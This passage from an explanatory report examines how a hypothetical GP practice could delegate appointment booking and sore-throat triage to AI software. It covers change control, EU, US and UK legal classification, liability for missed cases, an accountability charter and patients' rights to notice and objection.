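| The practice lowers a confidence threshold or makes a red flag less strict | Repeat all the tests, then restart at stage 1 for the sheets affected |
| The practice adds a minor complaint | Run all the tests for the new sheet and start it at stage 1 |
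| The practice includes a new group, such as patients who use an interpreter | Run silently for that group, then start it at stage 1 |
| The practice adds a safety question or shortens a time limit | Repeat the written and simulated cases, then return to the previous stage |
| The practice removes a group or switches off a sheet | Do it immediately, then check that the requests reach staff |

Sending a group of patients directly to staff must not wait for a test or a new release from the supplier, so the practice keeps a simple filter outside the AI system that can do this. When the GP discovers that the blood-pressure sheet has no question about nausea, she can exclude everyone on a thiazide that afternoon. The new question still needs testing, because it could confuse patients or push another question off the screen.

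The partners also need to watch for changes that nobody at the practice made. A merger could add 20,000 older patients, or the local pharmacy could close on Saturdays, and a disposition that was safe in June could then leave a patient without help in September. The version register won't record these changes because the software stays the same. Each month, the clinical owners check whether the patients and local services still match those in the tests, and move the affected sheets back to stage 1 if they don't.

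## Legal duties and responsibility for errors

The partners can decide how much to delegate, but they can't choose the legal duties that follow. In the EU, the US and the UK, booking an appointment and deciding how soon a patient needs care fall under different rules. The invented practice's software does both, so the legal duties depend on which functions the practice switches on. Four versions of this setup show which functions fall under which rules.

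- Plain booking arranges follow-ups that a doctor has ordered and asks nothing about symptoms.
- Booking with safety questions asks about chest pain, fainting, severe headache and weakness first.
- Delegated sorting sends patients with sore throats to self-care or a pharmacy before any clinician sees the request.
- Approved sorting does the same, but a clinician must approve each decision first.

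### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in point 5(d). The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises. Software that schedules medical appointments is outside point 5(d).

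Triaging patients with sore throats at a GP practice falls somewhere between these examples. Few of these patients have an emergency, but the system has to recognise those who do. The Commission's examples for point 5(d) don't include a GP triage tool, so it is uncertain whether the point covers one.

Point 5(a) might also apply if the practice is publicly funded. It covers systems that public bodies, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. The European Commission's web page of examples, *Essential Services*, classes software that prioritises home-care hours as high-risk, but not software that only identifies who should assess an application. Software that passes a request to the right nurse therefore seems to fall outside point 5(a), but software that refuses a patient an appointment may be covered.

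Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, including those that perform only a "narrow procedural task". The Commission's draft gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. The exemption's limits would probably exclude software that triages patients with sore throats.

- It does not cover software that scores or ranks cases, or makes a value judgement that matters to the decision.
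- It never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their health.
- It does not cover one part of a larger system if the parts together materially influence a decision about a person.
- A supplier cannot obtain it simply by requiring a human to approve the output.

Under the rule on larger systems, booking software could become subject to high-risk duties it would otherwise avoid if it is part of a connected system that also triages sore throats. The draft does not apply this rule to functions that are genuinely separable, so a practice that wants only follow-up bookings has a legal reason to buy booking software on its own.

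A pure rule engine may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. The invented practice can't rely on this, because it also uses a language model to check patients' free text.

### Medical-device law and the new dates

Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether it is one depends on its manufacturer's intended purpose, and advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. A supplier that advertises "safe triage" will find it hard to argue that its product only books appointments.

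Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a device is high-risk under the AI Act if an independent assessor (a notified body) must check it. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is currently in class IIa or higher, and those classes require a notified body. Software that triages patients with sore throats would therefore probably be high-risk, even if it isn't used for emergency triage.

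Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act treats software in class I medical devices, which manufacturers can mostly certify themselves, as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that self-certification doesn't exempt class I software from high-risk status. The Act's wording seems to favour Legal 500's reading that self-certified software is exempt, because it refers to products that must undergo third-party assessment.

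This disagreement could soon matter more. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission proposed changes to device law in December 2025. AboutPharma reports that these changes would put software for non-serious conditions, which might include a sore-throat tool, in class I. But Arnold & Porter, in its *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), did not expect Parliament's draft amendments to widen class I much. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 and wants to remove duplicate requirements for devices that use AI.

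The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but different rules apply to public authorities. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change.

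A product could be both a device and an emergency triage system. The Commission's draft appears to apply Annex III only when the device route doesn't apply, whereas Osborne Clarke thinks both routes apply at once. A cautious supplier would plan for December 2027. It will have little technical guidance, since the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems.

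Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Oversight must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a clinician to approve every triage decision, so reviewing decisions afterwards could satisfy them in principle. Giving a partner the power to stop the system but no time to read any cases probably would not satisfy them.

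### The US exclusions

US law is clearer about software that only books appointments. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a medical device, and specifically mentions "appointment schedules."

Some decision-support software is also excluded from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, notes that software that fails any one of these conditions is a device. Software that supports time-critical decisions is also a device, according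 to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

These conditions explain why triage software for patients is treated differently. A nurse who sees the patient's answers and the rule that produced a "self-care" recommendation can disagree with it. The patient usually lacks the training to do so and may follow the advice before any professional sees it. Even if a GP later reads a tenth of the decisions, the software still gives its recommendations directly to patients.

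Sorting that a clinician approves might therefore fall outside FDA regulation when delegated sorting would not. In the EU, the clinician's approval would not change whether the system is high-risk. Even in the US, approved sorting might still be regulated, because a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" can fail the condition about supporting a professional. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the agency's changes to its reading of that condition significant but "a bit confusing".

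The FDA does not enforce its requirements for every medical device. Under a 2022 policy, it does not intend to enforce them for software that asks about symptoms and recommends a suitable type of healthcare facility. The policy may cover a sore-throat tool, but it is less clear that it covers software that also closes the patient's request.

States add their own rules. Utah's waivers for its pilots cannot set aside federal device law. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a person. It does not apply to scheduling messages or messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. In Texas, healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care, normally by the day of treatment.

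### The UK: devices and clinical safety standards

The UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also considers the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that only books appointments is unlikely to be a device, while software that assesses symptoms and recommends care probably is. Arnold & Porter reports that the MHRA published more guidance on this boundary in July 2026, covering digital mental health products and tools that transcribe consultations.

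Great Britain's device classification rules come from an older EU directive and can place triage software in class I. The manufacturer then declares that its own product complies, so a class I registration isn't evidence that a regulator has tested the software. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In England, two NHS standards apply to health IT whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the system into use. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. They must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose.

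For the blood-pressure follow-ups, one entry in the hazard log might be "appointment booked after the latest safe date". The practice would record the possible harm, the causes, the software rule that prevents it, the remaining risk and who is responsible. It can use the supplier's safety case as a starting point, but the supplier doesn't know how many nurses the practice has or whether its receptionists read the escalation list. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the practice needs to check which versions are in force before it starts.

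### The four versions compared

These classifications are interpretations of the rules in late 2026. No regulator has issued them for the invented practice.

| Version | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain booking | Not high-risk, and probably not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device. The NHS standards probably apply in England. |
| Booking with safety questions | Uncertain: the questions may make it a device and therefore high-risk | Uncertain: the booking is excluded, but the questions may not be | Uncertain: the questions may make it a device. The NHS standards apply in England. |
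| Delegated sorting of sore throats | Probably a high-risk device. Uncertain whether it is also emergency triage. | Probably a device. Uncertain whether the FDA would enforce its rules. | Probably a device, but its class is uncertain. The NHS standards apply in England. |
| Approved sorting of sore throats | The same as delegated sorting | Uncertain: excluded only if it meets every condition for decision support | The same as delegated sorting |

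Removing the safety questions would make the software easier to classify as administrative, but it would also make the bookings more dangerous. The partners should keep the questions and ask the supplier to explain in writing how it has classified the product.

### Who answers for a missed case

A patient in England who is harmed would normally bring a claim against the practice. A state-backed scheme covers clinical negligence claims in NHS general practice, and the practice or the scheme may then try to recover money from the supplier. A contract can divide the cost between practice and supplier, but it can't take away the patient's right to claim.

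The EU's new Product Liability Directive may make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In the UK, it is less clear that software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

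Legal liability and professional responsibility don't always fall on the same person. A sensible division starts from who could have prevented the error.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The red-flag check missed wording that the supplier said it could detect | Developer | It built the check and made the claim |
| The blood-pressure sheet did not ask about nausea | Protocol owner | She approved the questions |
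| The nurse's call came late because nobody was covering for her | Practice | It controls staffing |
| The practice used an adults-only system for children | Practice | It went beyond the approved use |
| A GP read the case during a review and overlooked the symptom | Reviewing clinician | She had the facts in front of her |

These failures can combine. In the case of the man with the new blood-pressure tablet, the protocol omitted nausea, and then a call came late. The protocol owner is at fault for the omission only if a reasonable clinician would have included nausea, given what was known at the time. Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation, such as a medical practice, that changes an AI tool's purpose may take on the developer's duties under the AI Act.

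The reviewing clinician is the easiest person to blame unfairly. Under sample review, she sees only one in ten of the system's decisions, and only after patients have acted on them. She cannot change any of the decisions before they take effect, so it makes little sense to treat her as having made them.

The reviewing clinician should answer for her own failures, such as skipping half the sample or recognising a dangerous pattern and telling nobody. If the sample was too small to find rare errors, whoever chose its size is responsible. Her job description needs to make this clear, because listing her on a rota as "clinician responsible for AI decisions" encourages everyone else to pass complaints to her.

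The American Medical Association has taken a similar view since 2019. It says developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and must accept it. The argument is sound for faults that only the developer could have found, although doctors have an obvious interest in making it. It doesn't excuse a practice that ignored its own test results.

### The earned delegation charter

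In *Accountability for large language models in health care*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) propose settling responsibility before a system goes live. Under what they call "earned delegation", a language model may influence care only if the evidence matches the clinical risk, human oversight has enough time and authority to work, and someone is already responsible for each foreseeable failure. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another, so good test results aren't enough if no one is responsible for a foreseeable failure.

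The health service records all this in a charter. For an invented hospital chatbot that triages adults, Mourão and Juliasse name three people.

- The supplier's clinical safety officer answers for the model's performance and must announce any change of version.
- The hospital's deputy medical director answers for the approved use, the risk level and the design of the oversight.
- The head of emergency services answers for overriding the chatbot and reporting incidents.

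The charter excludes children and mental health crises. Before launch, the chatbot must run silently on local patients. After launch, staff check under-triage every month by age, sex and language, and look for signs that clinicians have started to agree with nearly everything the chatbot suggests.

The hospital also decides in advance when it must suspend the chatbot. It must do so if under-triage exceeds an agreed rate in two monthly reviews in a row, or after a single very serious case. The named clinical lead may suspend it at once and must do so within one working day of confirming a breach. The chatbot can return only after new tests and formal approval.

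The charter's main strength is that it would expose gaps while they are still easy to fix. If the supplier refuses to name anyone who will report model changes, the practice learns this before it signs the contract. But the worked example requires a clinician to confirm every decision about urgency, so the practice's delegated triage of sore throats would not meet this requirement. Mourão and Juliasse allow lighter oversight for low-risk administrative tasks, which probably suits the follow-up bookings better.

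The suspension rule is also slow. At 450 minor complaints a month, about 900 patients could go through a faulty system before its error rate exceeded the agreed rate twice, unless one of them suffered a very serious error. The practice's control charts and immediate stops would catch some faults sooner.

No institution has tested the charter. Mourão and Juliasse developed it from existing literature, without a formal consensus process, and have not estimated its cost. They suggest that services with few resources start by writing down the intended use, the excluded uses, the risk level and one accountable person, which a GP practice could do in an afternoon.

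### Notice, choice and a way to object

Patients need to know that software may decide on their request. In the EU, suppliers have had to make this clear since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of an AI telephone line, which must identify itself as AI at the start of a call and again during longer calls.

A notice that says only "You are talking to an AI system" would meet that requirement but leave out what matters most to the patient. The practice could instead write, "Software may answer your request before a clinician has read it. You can ask for a person at any time, and you won't wait longer if you do."

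Keeping a promise not to penalise patients who phone takes some planning. If the practice releases 40 routine appointments at 6 pm and app users book 30 overnight, patients who ring at 8 am can choose from only the remaining 10, even though nobody meant to disadvantage them. The practice can hold back appointments for callers in proportion to how many patients phoned the previous month, then compare waiting times for the two groups.

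Data protection law may also give patients a right to object. EU and UK rules restrict decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, with stricter conditions when the decisions use health data. European guidance lists decisions affecting access to health services as an example of a significant effect. Giving a patient an appointment on Thursday instead of Wednesday is unlikely to count, but sending a patient to self-care when he asked for a doctor might. Having staff review a sample of decisions afterwards probably doesn't make the original decisions human ones. The practice needs legal advice before it delegates the triage of sore throats to AI.

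UK law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires organisations that make such decisions to tell people about them, let them give their views, provide human intervention on request, and allow them to contest the outcome. The practice could put an "I don't agree" button next to every disposition. Pressing it would send the case to a nurse who can change the outcome, and any existing appointment would stay in place in the meantime. The nurse would then explain her decision to the patient. If hardly anyone presses the button, the reception lead should ring a few patients to ask whether they noticed it.

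### The professions' objections and the case for access

The Royal College of Nursing wants professionals to keep the final decision, and the American College of Physicians and Utah's medical licensing board have warned that routine decisions can involve clinical judgement. Both objections are stronger for triaging sore throats than for scheduling follow-ups that a doctor has already ordered.

Requiring a clinician's approval also slows patients' access to care, because safe requests have to wait along with dangerous ones. The shorter waits at practices using Smart Triage support this argument.

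Mourão and Juliasse cite a randomised trial with 2,069 patients in which a chatbot prepared people for specialist appointments. The average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and the results were similar whether or not staff helped patients use the chatbot. Specialists still saw the patients, so the trial supports using AI to collect information more than letting it make decisions.

The pair also cite an experiment in which language models identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when tested alone. Members of the public who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people using other resources. A system that works well for a confident writer with a clear complaint may help someone who is frightened or struggles with the language much less. Partners who justify delegation by better access should therefore check whether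 these patients, and those who never go online, are being seen any sooner.
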